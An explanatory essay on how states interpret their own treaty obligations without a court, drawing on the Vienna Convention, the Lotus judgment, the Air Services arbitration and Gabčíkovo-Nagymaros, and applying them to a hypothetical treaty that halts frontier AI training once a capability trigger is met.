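# Auto-interpretation in international law: how states judge their own treaty obligations, and what this means for AI halt conditions

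## Who reads a treaty when no court can

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law. Inside a country, a judge decides what an agreement requires in a particular case if the parties cannot agree. States usually decide for themselves what a treaty requires, because few treaties give a court or other agreed body the power to settle what they mean or whether the events they mention have happened. Each government reads the text, looks at the facts and acts on its own conclusion. International lawyers call this auto-interpretation.

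Berner (2016), in *Authentic Interpretation in Public International Law*, takes the term "auto-interpretation" from the jurist Leo Gross, who distinguished interpreting a rule from deciding a dispute under it. Berner applies the term to any unilateral interpretation of a rule by those it addresses. But a government applying a treaty has to judge facts as well as words, and auto-interpretation in the full sense covers both, wherever nobody else has authority to decide. Some treaties expressly leave a matter to a state's own judgment, in what lawyers call self-judging clauses, but a state also interprets an ordinary clause for itself if the parties gave nobody else authority to do so.

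Suppose companies in two states, A and B, train the most capable AI models. The states agree to halt frontier training (training models at or beyond the current best) once any model "can carry out most AI research without human help". A clause like this is a halt condition, and the capability that sets it off is the trigger. The states don't appoint anyone to decide when the trigger has been met.

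A's government has to settle what the words mean. "Most" could refer to the number of research tasks, the hours they take, or their contribution to progress. "AI research" may or may not include the engineering that keeps a large training run going. "Can" is probably harder to define. It could require only one success in a test, or it could require the model to do the work week after week. The government also has to decide whether it counts as human help if a person picks the question and then leaves the model alone for a month.

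A state also has to find out what happened. The evidence consists of test scores, logs of who stepped in and when, and records of unreleased models. A's officials can demand these from A's companies, but B's officials have to infer what happened from publications, electricity use and intelligence reports. The two governments could therefore agree on the meaning of every word in the clause and still disagree about what a model had done.

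The governments must then apply the words to the facts. Suppose both accept that "most" means more than half of a fixed list of 100 research tasks, and both accept a log showing that a model finished 60. In 15 of those 60, an engineer restarted a stalled run. If a restart counts as help, the model finished only 45 tasks unaided and training continues; otherwise the count is 60 and training stops. Application is worth separating from interpretation because it comes up only in a real case, when each side already knows which answer it would prefer. The restart question could also be treated as one about the meaning of "help", and lawyers disagree about where interpretation ends and application begins. A government's conclusion that the trigger has or has not occurred is called a determination. Under this agreement, A and B each make their own, and the two may differ.

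### Why there is usually no judge

International courts depend on consent. One state can bring another before the International Court of Justice in The Hague, the United Nations' principal court, only if both have accepted its jurisdiction. They can accept it in a clause of the treaty itself, in a special agreement covering a single dispute, or in a standing declaration under Article 36(2) of the Court's Statute. Lawyers call jurisdiction under these declarations compulsory, which is slightly misleading because states choose whether to make them. According to the International Court of Justice's *Declarations recognizing the jurisdiction of the Court as compulsory* (2022), a declaring state may sue only others that have accepted the same obligation, and must appear when one of them sues it. Article 36(2) covers the interpretation of treaties and the existence of facts that would amount to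 a breach. If A and B had both made unqualified declarations, the Court could therefore decide everything they would otherwise decide for themselves, even if their agreement never mentioned the Court.

Most states have not accepted the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Iceland deposited a declaration accepting it on 26 February 2026, and Karsu (2026), in *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction*, put the total at seventy-five of the 193 members of the United Nations. China, France, Russia and the United States have no declaration in force, so the United Kingdom is the only permanent member of the Security Council that has one. France ended its acceptance in 1974 and the United States in 1986, in each case after other states had sued it at the Court. The United Nations also lists states whose acceptance has expired or ended, including Brazil and Colombia.

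Even the figure of seventy-five overstates the Court's reach, because a state may attach conditions to its declaration. Canada is still on the list, but in August 2023 it narrowed its declaration and began to require at least six months' written notice from any state that intends to sue. The notice period gives Canada time to change the terms again before a case begins. Penny (2026), in *Compulsory in Name Only*, calls these changes an effective withdrawal.

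An advisory opinion from the International Court of Justice is a partial way around the need for consent. Certain international organs may request one, according to the Court's *Handbook* (2019), so the General Assembly could ask the Court about a halt condition without A's or B's agreement. Other governments would take the opinion seriously, but it would not bind either party.

Treaty-makers can also fill the gap in advance by writing a dispute clause, and the political scientist Barbara Koremenos has measured how often they do. She drew a random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, the published register of treaties, and had trained coders record hundreds of features of each. In *What's Left Out and Why?*, Koremenos (2012) breaks the sample down into 103 agreements on economics, 43 on the environment, 41 on human rights and 47 on security. About half of the agreements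 contain some provision for resolving disputes, as Koremenos (2016) reports in *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of her book on the project. Fewer than a third of the environmental agreements have one, and about twice that share of the human rights agreements do. Given the group sizes, the share for economic and security agreements combined must also be roughly half.

That half is an upper limit on the share of treaties that provide for a judge, because Koremenos counts everything from encouragement to hold friendly negotiations to mandatory adjudication. A promise to talk still lets each state keep its own reading of the treaty. The overall share is also a poor guide to what two military rivals would sign, because it depends on the mix of subjects. Her economic group, by far the largest, includes investment treaties, which routinely have arbitration clauses.

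Guzman, in *The Cost of Credibility*, treats mandatory dispute clauses as the exception in international agreements and explains why states don't appoint a judge more often. Such a clause makes compliance more likely because a state that violates the agreement faces heavier consequences. But when a violation does occur, the clause leaves the parties worse off as a group, and states weigh that loss against the gain in credibility. On this account, governments may deliberately leave out a dispute clause even when they fully intend to honor the agreement.

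A and B's security agreement is unusual because it combines a vague trigger with no provision for disputes. Drafters who cannot be precise tend to appoint somebody to fill in the detail later. *Explaining Away the Human Rights Dummy* (Koremenos and Hong, 2012) cites a statistically significant tendency for less precise agreements to hand disputes to an international body. It also classes only 19 per cent of the security agreements in its sample as vague to any degree. Governments have reasons to write a vague clause and appoint no one to interpret it, since a loose phrase is easier to sign and neither side has to trust an outsider's judgement, but they don't usually do so.

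### Readings that bind both sides

When a court does have jurisdiction, its reading binds only the states before it, even if they read the treaty differently. Hernández points out in *Interpretative Authority and the International Judiciary* that international law has no centralised judiciary like those of domestic systems, and that in theory a court's interpretation ranks no higher than a scholar's, apart from its effect on the parties. In practice, other states and tribunals follow judicial reasoning closely. Zarbiyev (2023) observes in *A Quiet Revolution in the Making?* that no treaty or code ranks the possible interpreters, and governments have resisted attempts to supply a ranking. In 2008 the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body for the main treaty on civil and political rights, drafted a comment under which its views in individual cases would be legally binding. The Committee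 removed the passage after several states objected, including the United States, which called it an "extraordinary assertion of authority".

The parties can also bind themselves by agreeing on a reading. This is called authentic interpretation, and Berner writes that it traditionally comes from whoever made the rule and has the same legal value as the rule. Lawyers usually cite a 1923 advisory opinion of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's Court, on the Polish-Czechoslovak frontier at Jaworzina. The judges wrote that only whoever "has power to modify or suppress" a rule can interpret it authoritatively. Zarbiyev cautions that many citations leave out the context of that passage, which addressed whether an intergovernmental conference could interpret its own earlier decision and did not concern a treaty.

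The Jaworzina reasoning still applies to treaties. A cannot amend the agreement without B, so A cannot settle its meaning without B either. Each government's reading is only one party's reading, however carefully its lawyers prepared it.

The binding force of an interpretation agreed by a treaty's parties is less settled than it used to be. In 1966 the International Law Commission, the UN body of jurists that drafts codes of international law, said that an agreed interpretation "must be read into the treaty". In 2018 it concluded that such agreements "are not necessarily legally binding". Zarbiyev describes this shift as a quiet revolution, and most governments did not engage with it. Berner, by contrast, argues that such authentic interpretation is effectively law-making, subject only to the limits on the parties' power to make treaties.

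Parties who want certainty can write into the treaty that their agreed interpretations are binding. Polzin's *Authentic Interpretations and International Courts* gives the example of the North American Free Trade Agreement, under which a commission of ministers from Canada, Mexico and the United States could issue interpretations that bound arbitral tribunals. After the commission issued its first interpretation in 2001, one tribunal, in *Pope & Talbot v. Canada*, insisted on checking whether the ministers had interpreted the agreement or quietly amended it, while two later tribunals declined to second-guess them. The World Trade Organization's founding agreement lets three quarters of its members adopt an interpretation, but in a treaty between two parties, both would have to agree. A and B could agree next year on a list of tests that defines "most AI research", and that would help a good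 deal. But once a model arrives that only one of them thinks has crossed the line, a procedure that needs both signatures will probably produce no interpretation.

### The rules for a state reading alone

A government that interprets its own treaty obligations is still not free to pick whatever meaning suits it. Articles 31 and 32 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set out how to read a treaty. France and the United States never joined the Convention, but Zarbiyev notes that lawyers consistently describe these rules as customary international law. Customary law can bind states that have not joined a treaty containing the same rules.

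Article 31 requires a reader to interpret a treaty in good faith, meaning honestly and reasonably, and to give its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. Context includes the preamble, the annexes, and side agreements that the parties made when they concluded the treaty. A term carries a special meaning only if the parties so intended. These rules already exclude some readings for A and B. "Most" does not ordinarily mean "all", so A could not justify further training by pointing out that its model still fails at one kind of experiment. If the purpose stated in the preamble is to stop before AI systems take over their own development, A would also struggle to defend a reading of "can" under which no model qualifies until A's laboratories have stopped using human researchers.

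Article 31(3) also requires the reader to take account of any later agreement between the parties about the treaty's interpretation or application, any later practice in applying it that establishes their agreement on its meaning, and any other relevant rules of international law that apply between them. One state's conduct alone does not meet the test for practice, because it shows only what that state thinks. But under the International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions, the other side's silence may amount to acceptance where the circumstances call for some reaction. Suppose A announces that restarting a stalled run is not "human help", declares that a model has therefore set off the trigger, and calls for a halt. If B disagrees, it should object promptly, because its silence could be taken as acceptance of A's reading.

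Article 32 then allows supplementary material, mainly the drafts, the negotiating records and the circumstances in which the parties concluded the treaty. A reader may use this material to confirm the meaning reached under Article 31, but may use it to determine the meaning only where Article 31 leaves the text ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. The text is arguably ambiguous about the fifteen restarts. If the record shows that B proposed "with minimal human help" and A refused the phrase, that is evidence that the parties meant even small interventions to count as help.

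Neither article mentions a court. Both govern how to interpret a treaty, whoever is interpreting it, so a foreign ministry working alone must follow the same rules as a panel of judges. Under Berner's standard, which suits a ministry well, the correct interpretation is the one closest to the parties' shared will as expressed in the text, regardless of the interpreter's own preference. But no one has the authority to review the ministry's interpretation.

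The rules also leave room for different readings. The drafters of Article 31 intended no hierarchy among its elements, so a reader who relies on ordinary meaning and one who relies on purpose can both claim to have followed it. Hans Kelsen, the Austrian legal theorist, compared a legal norm to a frame that whoever applies it has to fill in, and rejected as a fiction the idea that it always has a single correct reading. Two ministries could work through Articles 31 and 32 in good faith and still disagree about the restarts. The articles would not help them settle the facts either, because they deal only with the meaning of words. They set no standard of proof and give neither government a right to see the other's evidence. If A's logs record fifteen restarts and B's intelligence service believes there were forty, the two governments cannot use the Vienna rules to determine which number is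 right.

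## The Lotus judgment and what it left states free to do

When the rules of treaty interpretation do not settle a question, a government needs to know whether the doubt leaves it free to act. The usual authority is the Lotus case, a 1927 judgment about a shipping accident. Lawyers cite it for the Lotus principle, that a state may do whatever no rule of international law forbids. This principle is broader than what the judges wrote. The judges also did not hold that each state decides for itself what the law forbids, although it is easy to infer this from the principle.

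### A collision and a prosecution

Just before midnight on 2 August 1926, the French mail steamer Lotus struck the Turkish collier Boz-Kourt on the high seas off the Greek island of Lesbos. The collier broke in two and sank, killing eight Turkish nationals. When the Lotus reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities asked Lieutenant Demons, the French officer who had been on watch, to come ashore and give evidence, and then arrested him. They also arrested the collier's captain, Hassan Bey. A criminal court in the city overruled Demons's objection that it had no jurisdiction. On 15 September it sentenced him to eighty days in prison and a fine of twenty-two pounds, and gave Hassan Bey a slightly heavier penalty.

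France maintained that only French courts could try an officer for what he had done aboard a French ship at sea. At first each government acted on its own view of the law. Turkey's court went ahead with the trial, while French diplomats protested and demanded the lieutenant's release. On 2 September Turkey said it would not object to sending the dispute to The Hague. France accepted four days later, and in October the two governments signed a special agreement to send it there. The agreement did not suspend the Turkish proceedings.

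A convention signed at Lausanne in 1923 required questions of jurisdiction between Turkey and the other parties to be decided by "principles of international law". In their special agreement, France and Turkey asked the Permanent Court of International Justice whether Turkey's prosecution of Demons conflicted with those principles and, if so, with which ones. The judges split six to six, and the President, Max Huber, used his casting vote in Turkey's favour. One of the six dissenters, Judge Moore, objected only to the article of the Turkish penal code behind the prosecution. He agreed with the majority that no rule reserved such cases to the courts of the country whose ship caused the damage, so the vote on that question was in effect seven to five.

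### The reasoning on pages 18 and 19

France argued that Turkey had to point to a rule giving it jurisdiction, while Turkey argued that it had jurisdiction unless some rule took it away. Which position the court adopted mattered because national courts had reached conflicting decisions in the few earlier collision cases.

The Court chose Turkey's starting point for two reasons. First, the parties had asked in their special agreement which principles Turkey had violated, not which principles might permit the prosecution. The second, more general reason made the case famous: the rules that bind states come from "their own free will", as expressed in treaties or in generally accepted usage. The Court concluded that "[r]estrictions upon the independence of States cannot therefore be presumed."

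In the very next sentence, the Court says that a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory unless a permissive rule allows it. Turkish police therefore could not lawfully have gone to Marseille to arrest Demons. Later in the judgment, the Court added that even a warship at the scene of a collision could not lawfully put an officer aboard the foreign vessel to take evidence.

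But Demons was in Constantinople when the police arrested him, and the Court treated a state's exercise of jurisdiction within its own territory over events abroad as a separate matter. It found no general prohibition on this. International law leaves states "in this respect a wide measure of discretion", which prohibitive rules limit only in certain cases. In other cases, each state may adopt the principles it thinks best, and the law can require only that it stay within those limits.

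The Court spent most of the rest of the judgment looking for a rule that barred Turkey from prosecuting. France argued that foreign courts rarely prosecuted anyone after a collision, and that this proved a custom. The Court replied that the rarity showed only that states had often abstained, and that a custom exists only if they abstain because they feel obliged to. The deaths were an effect felt on a Turkish ship, which the Court treated like Turkish territory for this purpose. It concluded that both France and Turkey could prosecute.

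### Three claims that people run together

The claim that restrictions are not presumed is the Court's own. Anyone who alleges a breach has to produce the rule.

The majority used the words "in this respect" to limit the discretion they described to jurisdiction. They never made the broader claim that "everything which is not prohibited is permitted". That wording comes from Judge Loder's dissent, where he used it to describe a Turkish argument that he thought the majority had wrongly accepted.

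The third claim, that each state judges for itself what is forbidden, does not follow from the other two, because it concerns who decides and they concern what the law contains. Even if France had won the argument about the starting point, so that states needed a permissive rule before they could act, a state with no court above it would still have had to judge for itself whether it had permission. Turkey's starting point is also compatible with having a judge, since the Court applied it in this case. The Court described its task as "itself ascertaining what the international law is" and searched beyond the parties' arguments, so it did not treat Turkey's own opinion as decisive.

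States judge their own obligations because they have not agreed to let anyone else do it, and this would be true even without the Lotus judgment. In practice, though, self-judgment and the Lotus presumption of freedom reinforce each other. A government with no judge above it first concludes that no rule forbids what it wants to do, and then relies on the presumption. The presumption has judicial authority behind it, but the conclusion that no rule applies is only that government's opinion.

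Judge Altamira, who also dissented, thought a state's freedom to apply its criminal law to foreigners in such cases depended on the consent of the other states concerned and ended as soon as they protested. This rule would have stopped Turkey from relying on its own view, but only by letting France block the prosecution with a protest.

### Critics and defenders

The other dissenters attacked the starting point. Lord Finlay thought the question under the special agreement was whether international law authorised the prosecution, and he refused to require France to produce a definite rule against it. Judge Nyholm thought the absence of a rule was merely a fact, from which nobody could deduce a legal permission. The legal scholar D'Amato later made a version of the objection that seems stronger. In a passage quoted in *The Framework of Obligation and the Framework of Authorization*, he argued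 that one state's freedom to act always restricts somebody else's. Turkey's freedom to prosecute restricted the freedom of French ships to sail under French law alone, and a presumption in favour of freedom does not determine whose freedom comes first.

The argument returned when the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice (ICJ) whether international law "permitted" the threat or use of nuclear weapons in any circumstance. Some states objected that the word implied they needed permission, and they cited the Lotus judgment. Others answered that the passages from Lotus did not fit such different circumstances. The ICJ (1996) did not settle this dispute. It found the point "without particular significance" because the nuclear powers before it had accepted, or at least not disputed, that humanitarian law restricted them. Elsewhere in the opinion, though, it observed that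 states outlaw particular weapons by prohibiting them, and that no rule makes a weapon's legality depend on specific authorisation.

The Court then said that it could not conclude definitively whether using nuclear weapons would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence. The judges disagreed about whether this left states free to use them. As *The Framework of Obligation and the Framework of Authorization* records, Judge Guillaume reasoned that if the law is silent, "States remain free to act as they intend." President Bedjaoui denied that anyone could infer such a freedom, because the Permanent Court had authorised Turkey to act, whereas the present Court was neither authorising nor prohibiting the use of nuclear weapons. Judge Shahabuddeen, dissenting, argued that sovereignty could not include a right to wipe out every other state, whether or not a rule prohibited it.

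The ICJ came closer to the Lotus approach in *Unilateral Declaration of Independence* (2010). The General Assembly had asked it in 2008 whether Kosovo's declaration of independence was "in accordance with international law". The judges treated this as asking only whether any rule prohibited the declaration, and they found none. The main opinion never cites the Lotus case. According to the blog post *not liking lotus in kosovo* (2010), only one of the nine separate opinions discusses it.

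*Declaration of Judge Simma* (2010) calls the Court's approach "an old, tired view of international law". Simma agreed with the result but thought that the law could be deliberately silent, and that conduct might be tolerated without being permitted, let alone desirable. The criticism is partly unfair, because the Court did say that an act may break no rule without being the exercise of a right, though it declined to say whether Kosovo was exercising one.

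Vöhringer (2021), in *State Jurisdiction and the Permissiveness of International Law*, defends the Lotus presumption but drops the idea that all law comes from the will of states. On this account, a reader should begin by looking for a prohibition, which may come from a source to which the state never consented. The ban on torture, for example, binds even states that have joined no treaty against it. If states instead needed authority for everything they did, they could not respond to an unexpected pandemic until a rule had formed that allowed it.

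Serdy (2026) defends the judgment on the narrower ground that, when two ships collide, each flag state may prosecute if part of the offence took place aboard its own ship. Governments disliked even this rule, and treaties of 1952, 1958 and 1982 reserved prosecutions over high-seas collisions to the flag state of the accused's ship and the accused's state of nationality.

Serdy also lists five propositions that critics wrongly attribute to the case:

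- Any state may by default try anyone for acts committed anywhere.
- The absence of a prohibition creates a positive right, which excuses incidental breaches of other obligations.
- A state may prosecute simply because the victim was its national.
- Ships are floating pieces of their flag state's territory.
- The judgment promotes the reach of national law abroad, and that reach is an evil.

The notion that each state is the judge of its own freedom is not on the list, but it belongs there.

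### When a halt clause is silent

Suppose A and B agree that a model has met their trigger, so both must halt frontier training. Their text does not mention running existing models or distillation (training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's outputs). Before either government can rely on the presumption, it must establish by ordinary interpretation that the clause really is silent on these activities. The Permanent Court likewise read the Lausanne convention first and turned to general law only because the text referred to it.

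Running a finished model is not training in any normal sense of the word, so the clause probably leaves both states free to do it. The company in A that built the triggering model could stop training, put 50,000 copies of the model to work on AI research and save the results for the day the halt ends. B has the same legal freedom but a weaker model. The agreement's silence on running finished models therefore favours whichever state is ahead when the halt begins, and the advantage grows with the number of chips that state owns. B would reply that the agreement was meant to stop AI systems from taking over their own development. That is a fair appeal to purpose, but purpose helps a reader choose between meanings that a word can bear, and "training" can hardly mean running a finished model. The clause would cover copies that kept updating their own weights as they worked, because that is training.

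Distillation is a form of training, so the clause covers it whenever the resulting model is at or beyond the current best, but not when the model is weaker. This gap could help B, the state that is behind, because its companies may be able to query A's models and train on the answers. It also helps A. If a distilled model needs a tenth of the computing power to run, A can run ten times as many copies on the same chips.

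Vöhringer argues that a general prohibition in a treaty reverses the presumption, so that a state must show that an exception covers its conduct. If the clause halted "all training except safety testing", A would have to show that a distillation run was safety testing. But a treaty can cover a subject without prohibiting everything within it. Vöhringer cites the Haya de la Torre case of 1951, in which the ICJ found that a convention on asylum had no definite rule on whether Colombia must hand a refugee over to Peru, and held that this silence imposed no obligation. Likewise, an agreement about training does not by itself forbid A to run models.

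Disputes under the collision treaties suggest what A and B would argue about. Serdy describes a 2020 arbitration over two Indian fishermen shot dead by Italian soldiers guarding a merchant ship. The 1982 treaty would have kept the case out of India's courts if the shooting had been an "incident of navigation". The tribunal held that it was not, because the soldiers had no part in steering the ship, and that India had jurisdiction alongside Italy. A and B would have similar disputes over what counts as "frontier training", but they would have no tribunal to settle them.

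A's freedom is limited even where the clause doesn't address an activity. A distillation run that produced a model beyond the current best would breach the halt itself, even without a ban on distillation. A also gains no right that B must respect, so B remains free to retaliate in any way that no rule forbids, perhaps by refusing to sell A chipmaking equipment.

A negotiator who wants distillation banned would probably gain little by only blocking a clause that allows it. At Lausanne, the drafters discarded both a Turkish proposal to cover crimes committed abroad and a draft that limited Turkish courts to crimes committed in Turkey. The Permanent Court drew no conclusion from either decision and applied general international law, which favoured the state that wanted to act. It is safer to list the permitted activities and prohibit everything else, including new activities. The drawback is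 the same as in Vöhringer's pandemic example. If a deployed model turned out to have a dangerous flaw that only retraining could fix, and retraining was not on the list, A would have to wait for B's consent.

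## The Air Services arbitration and acting on one's own reading

A government that thinks another state has broken a rule, and wants to respond before any court has looked at the matter, relies on the Air Services arbitration, a 1978 case between the United States and France about a change of aircraft in London. The arbitrators wrote that each state establishes its legal situation for itself, and lawyers often quote the phrase in support of auto-interpretation. The International Law Commission (2001) later drafted articles on countermeasures, which are otherwise unlawful acts, without force, that a state takes to make another return to compliance. Under those articles, however, a state that wrongly accuses another and retaliates may itself be in breach.

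### The dispute over a smaller aircraft

A 1946 agreement and an exchange of notes in 1960 let American airlines fly from the West Coast to Paris by way of London. Pan American World Airways (Pan Am) had flown the route on and off until March 1975. On 20 February 1978 it told the French aviation authority that it would resume the service on 1 May, with six flights a week each way. Passengers bound for Paris would change in London from a Boeing 747 to a smaller Boeing 727, which airlines call a change of gauge.

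The agreement regulated changes of gauge on French and American territory but did not mention changes in other countries. France read the silence as a prohibition and refused permission on 14 March, while the United States thought it left airlines free to make such changes. According to the United Nations' *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978), the official text of the award, the two governments had apparently never discussed the point in more than thirty years.

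Pan Am flew anyway. On 1 and 2 May the French police only wrote reports. On 3 May they surrounded the 727 at Orly airport and told the captain to return to London with the passengers and freight still aboard. Pan Am then suspended the service.

The United States proposed binding arbitration the next day, 4 May, provided that Pan Am could keep flying in the meantime. On 9 May the US airline regulator, the Civil Aeronautics Board, ordered two French airlines to file their schedules, the first step in a retaliation procedure. France accepted arbitration in principle on 13 May and protested against the order. On 31 May the Board issued a second order, which would have stopped Air France's three weekly flights between Paris and Los Angeles from 12 July, for as long as France kept Pan Am out.

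The governments signed an agreement to arbitrate on 11 July, one day before the ban was due to start. The agreement required the Board to cancel its orders at once and allowed Pan Am to make 95 flights each way while the case went on, so the ban never took effect. France later complained that the United States had kept the orders in place during the talks to pressure it into binding arbitration, when the 1946 agreement provided only for advisory arbitration. The United States denied any undue pressure, but the dates fit France's account quite well.

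In its award of 9 December, the tribunal held by two votes to one that an American airline could change gauge in London as long as the service remained continuous. The majority treated activities in third countries as generally permitted unless specifically prohibited, much as the Permanent Court had reasoned in the Lotus case. Paul Reuter, the dissenting arbitrator, thought the negotiators had knowingly left a disagreement unresolved, so Pan Am still needed French consent. All three arbitrators agreed that the United States had been entitled to act as it did against the French airlines. This second answer is the famous one, although the parties had asked for it only as a non-binding opinion.

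### Paragraphs 81 to 99

The tribunal began from the premise that "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States". A state that thinks another has violated an obligation may respond with countermeasures, within the limits that international law sets on armed force.

The arbitrators made an exception for special obligations under particular treaties, notably where an international organisation has its own machinery. The International Law Commission points out that a World Trade Organization member, for example, needs authorisation from the organisation's Dispute Settlement Body before it can suspend trade concessions because another member has ignored a ruling. A and B's agreement has no such machinery, but they could still add a ban on resuming training in response to a suspected breach.

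A countermeasure must also have "some degree of equivalence" with the alleged breach. France argued that the ban would cost Air France far more than Pan Am had lost, and that it took away an undisputed right in retaliation for the denial of a disputed one. The tribunal answered that it also had to weigh the principles at stake, not just the losses. The United States had similar agreements with many other countries, so the French position could affect much more than the Paris route. Neither side had supplied enough evidence for a firm comparison, and the tribunal concluded only that the American measures did "not appear to be clearly disproportionate". Reuter accepted the method but recorded serious doubts about the result. The test is loose, and weighing principle as well as damage could justify severe countermeasures in a dispute over AI, where each government may think its survival is at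 stake.

France also argued that the two governments had a duty to consult and that retaliation was a last resort. The arbitrators declined to ban countermeasures during negotiations, though they saw the appeal of a rule that negotiating states must not aggravate their dispute. They thought countermeasures were meant to restore equality between the parties and keep them negotiating. Grounding Air France's flights would "restore in a negative way the symmetry of the initial positions", since neither side's airline would then be flying its route.

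The arbitrators also warned that one countermeasure may provoke another and make the conflict worse. They said a state should therefore use countermeasures with great moderation, as "a wager on the wisdom, not on the weakness of the other Party", and make a genuine effort to settle the dispute. They counted the United States' offer of a faster way to settle this dispute in its favour.

The last paragraphs consider whether a state loses its right to take countermeasures when the dispute can go to arbitration. The United States had argued that a state should keep the right, at least until tribunals could order immediate interim measures, because otherwise the accused state would have no reason to hurry. The tribunal largely agreed. A state that has promised to arbitrate keeps the right until a tribunal is ready to act, and then loses it only to the extent that the tribunal's interim orders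 can achieve what the countermeasures were meant to achieve. Until then, the state may take countermeasures but must do everything in its power to speed up the arbitration. The arbitrators thought this might even make governments more willing to accept arbitration clauses.

### Whether a French breach mattered

In paragraph 74, the tribunal wrote that it had to consider whether the American action was lawful "regardless of the answer to the question of substance", which was whether France had broken the agreement. In paragraph 81, it wrote that the right to respond arises when there is a violation "in one State's view". Together, these passages suggest that a state's sincere belief that the other side has breached is enough to make retaliation lawful, even if that belief is wrong.

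Paragraph 74 can also be read more narrowly. In its next sentence, the arbitrators assume that France had violated the agreement and ask whether the United States might still have broken its own obligations. They may have meant only that a French breach would not by itself excuse whatever the United States did in reply. The outcome doesn't show which reading is correct, because the United States won on both questions.

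The International Law Commission adopted the narrower reading. It stated in its commentary that the tribunal had found an actual French breach and had not decided that an unjustified belief would have been enough. The first point is slightly overstated. The tribunal noted that the question about Pan Am's rights did not require it to decide whether anything amounted to a breach, and it held only that American airlines had the right to change aircraft in London. That holding comes close to finding that France broke the agreement by turning the 727 away. The Commission's reading is also more consistent with what a countermeasure is. The other state's wrongful act excuses an otherwise unlawful response, so the response is not excused if there was no wrongful act.

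### The 2001 articles

The Commission's articles on state responsibility are not a treaty, but government lawyers usually start with them. Under Article 49, a state may take countermeasures only against a state that is actually responsible for a wrongful act, which the Commission calls an objective standard. A state can act on its own assessment without anyone's permission, but it "acts at its peril" and may incur responsibility for its own conduct if the assessment turns out to be wrong, even if the mistake was honest.

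A state that is right about the breach must also meet other conditions:

- The measure must aim to make the other state comply, not to punish it, and must end as soon as that state has complied.
- The measure must not involve force or violate fundamental human rights, humanitarian bans on reprisals or other rules from which no state may depart. The state must also go on respecting diplomats and any dispute procedure that applies.
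- The effects must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights in question.
- The state must first call on the other to comply, give notice of the measure and offer to negotiate. It may skip the notice and the offer for urgent measures that it needs to preserve its rights.
- The state must suspend the measure once the wrongful act has ceased and the dispute is before a court or tribunal that can bind both sides, unless the other state is not cooperating with the proceedings in good faith.
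- The measure should, as far as possible, allow the state to resume its own obligations afterwards.

The articles' proportionality rule is stricter than the one in the 1978 award. The arbitrators had asked only whether the American measures were clearly disproportionate, and the Commission avoided such a negative test because it might leave too much room for abuse. On pending cases, though, the articles are arguably more favorable to the injured state. It may keep its measures during proceedings if the other state's wrongful act continues, and a case before a tribunal set up for a single dispute doesn't count as pending until the tribunal's members are in place.

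Some members of the Commission disliked the whole subject of countermeasures. A casebook's notes on the *Air Services Agreement Case* (1978) report that many members from developing countries feared that powerful states would use countermeasures to pressure weaker ones, which could not realistically reply in kind. This objection would apply less to a halt agreement between two leading AI powers than to one that also bound smaller states.

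The Commission distinguishes countermeasures from retorsion, which is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation, such as an embargo or a cut in voluntary aid. If A has never promised to sell B advanced chips, it can stop selling them because of a mere suspicion about B's models. This is probably the safest response for a government that is unsure of its evidence.

### Material breach and reacting too early

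The law of treaties separately allows a party to suspend or terminate a two-party treaty if the other party commits a material breach. Suspension lifts the treaty obligation for a time and termination ends the treaty, whereas a countermeasure leaves the obligation in force and excuses a temporary failure to perform it. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention defines a material breach as an unjustified repudiation of the treaty or the violation of a provision essential to its object or purpose. Frontier training after the trigger would almost certainly qualify, since the purpose of A and B's agreement is to stop such training.

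The Air Services tribunal did not ask whether any French breach was material, though both governments had argued the point. According to the casebook's notes, this suggests that a state may take countermeasures even for a minor breach, but may not suspend or terminate a treaty for one. Whether a state can choose freely between the two responses after a material breach is less clear, according to the notes. The Commission treats the two responses as distinct.

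Under Article 65 of the Convention, a state that wants to suspend or terminate a treaty must notify the other parties, explain why, and normally wait at least three months for objections. The wait can be shorter in cases of special urgency, and a government that thought a rival was close to automating AI research would surely claim that exception.

The leading judgment on reacting too early is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a joint system of dams on the Danube. After strong criticism at home, Hungary suspended work on its part in 1989 and then abandoned the works at Nagymaros. In November 1991 Czechoslovakia began building a substitute on its own territory. Hungary protested, and on 19 May 1992 it gave notice that it would terminate the treaty on 25 May. In October Czechoslovakia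 dammed the river and diverted 80 to 90 per cent of its water.

The Court held, by eleven votes to four, that Hungary's notice had not ended the treaty. Czechoslovakia broke the treaty only when it diverted the river. Building the works beforehand was lawful, so Hungary had no breach to rely on in May. Hungary had correctly foreseen the diversion five months ahead, but the Court still found its termination "premature". The Court added that Hungary had in any case prejudiced its right to terminate by breaking the treaty first.

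The Court also ruled against Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river. Slovakia, its successor in the case, argued as a fallback that the diversion was a countermeasure. The Court accepted that Hungary had acted wrongfully and that Czechoslovakia had repeatedly asked it to resume work. But it found the diversion disproportionate because taking control of a shared river deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. Each side had to compensate the other unless they agreed otherwise, and the treaty remained in force despite breaches by both.

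The distinction between preparing and acting matters for a halt agreement because much of what A can observe of B's conduct is preparation, such as building data centres, buying chips and recruiting staff. On the Court's reasoning, none of this breaches a promise not to train, even if A is sure what it is for. A would have to wait until the training run began, which is harder to see from outside than the construction of a data centre.

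### When A resumes training

Suppose that in March A's intelligence service reports that an unreleased model in B can do most AI research without human help. A decides that the trigger has occurred, stops frontier training at home and calls on B to do the same. B replies that its engineers still restart stalled runs, so no halt is required, but says that it has paused frontier training while the two states talk. In June A sees that B's data centres are running at full load and concludes that B lied about the pause. A gives notice, offers to negotiate and resumes training.

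A has made two determinations, one about the trigger and one about B's conduct. The legal result depends on both.

| What was true | B's position | A's resumed training |
|---|---|---|
| The trigger had occurred and B was still training | In breach, even if it honestly believed that no halt was due | A breach too, unless A can justify it as a countermeasure or has validly suspended the agreement |
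| The trigger had occurred but B had paused, and its data centres were running finished models | In compliance | A breach with no excuse |
| The trigger had not occurred | Free to train | Lawful, because neither state yet had a duty to halt |

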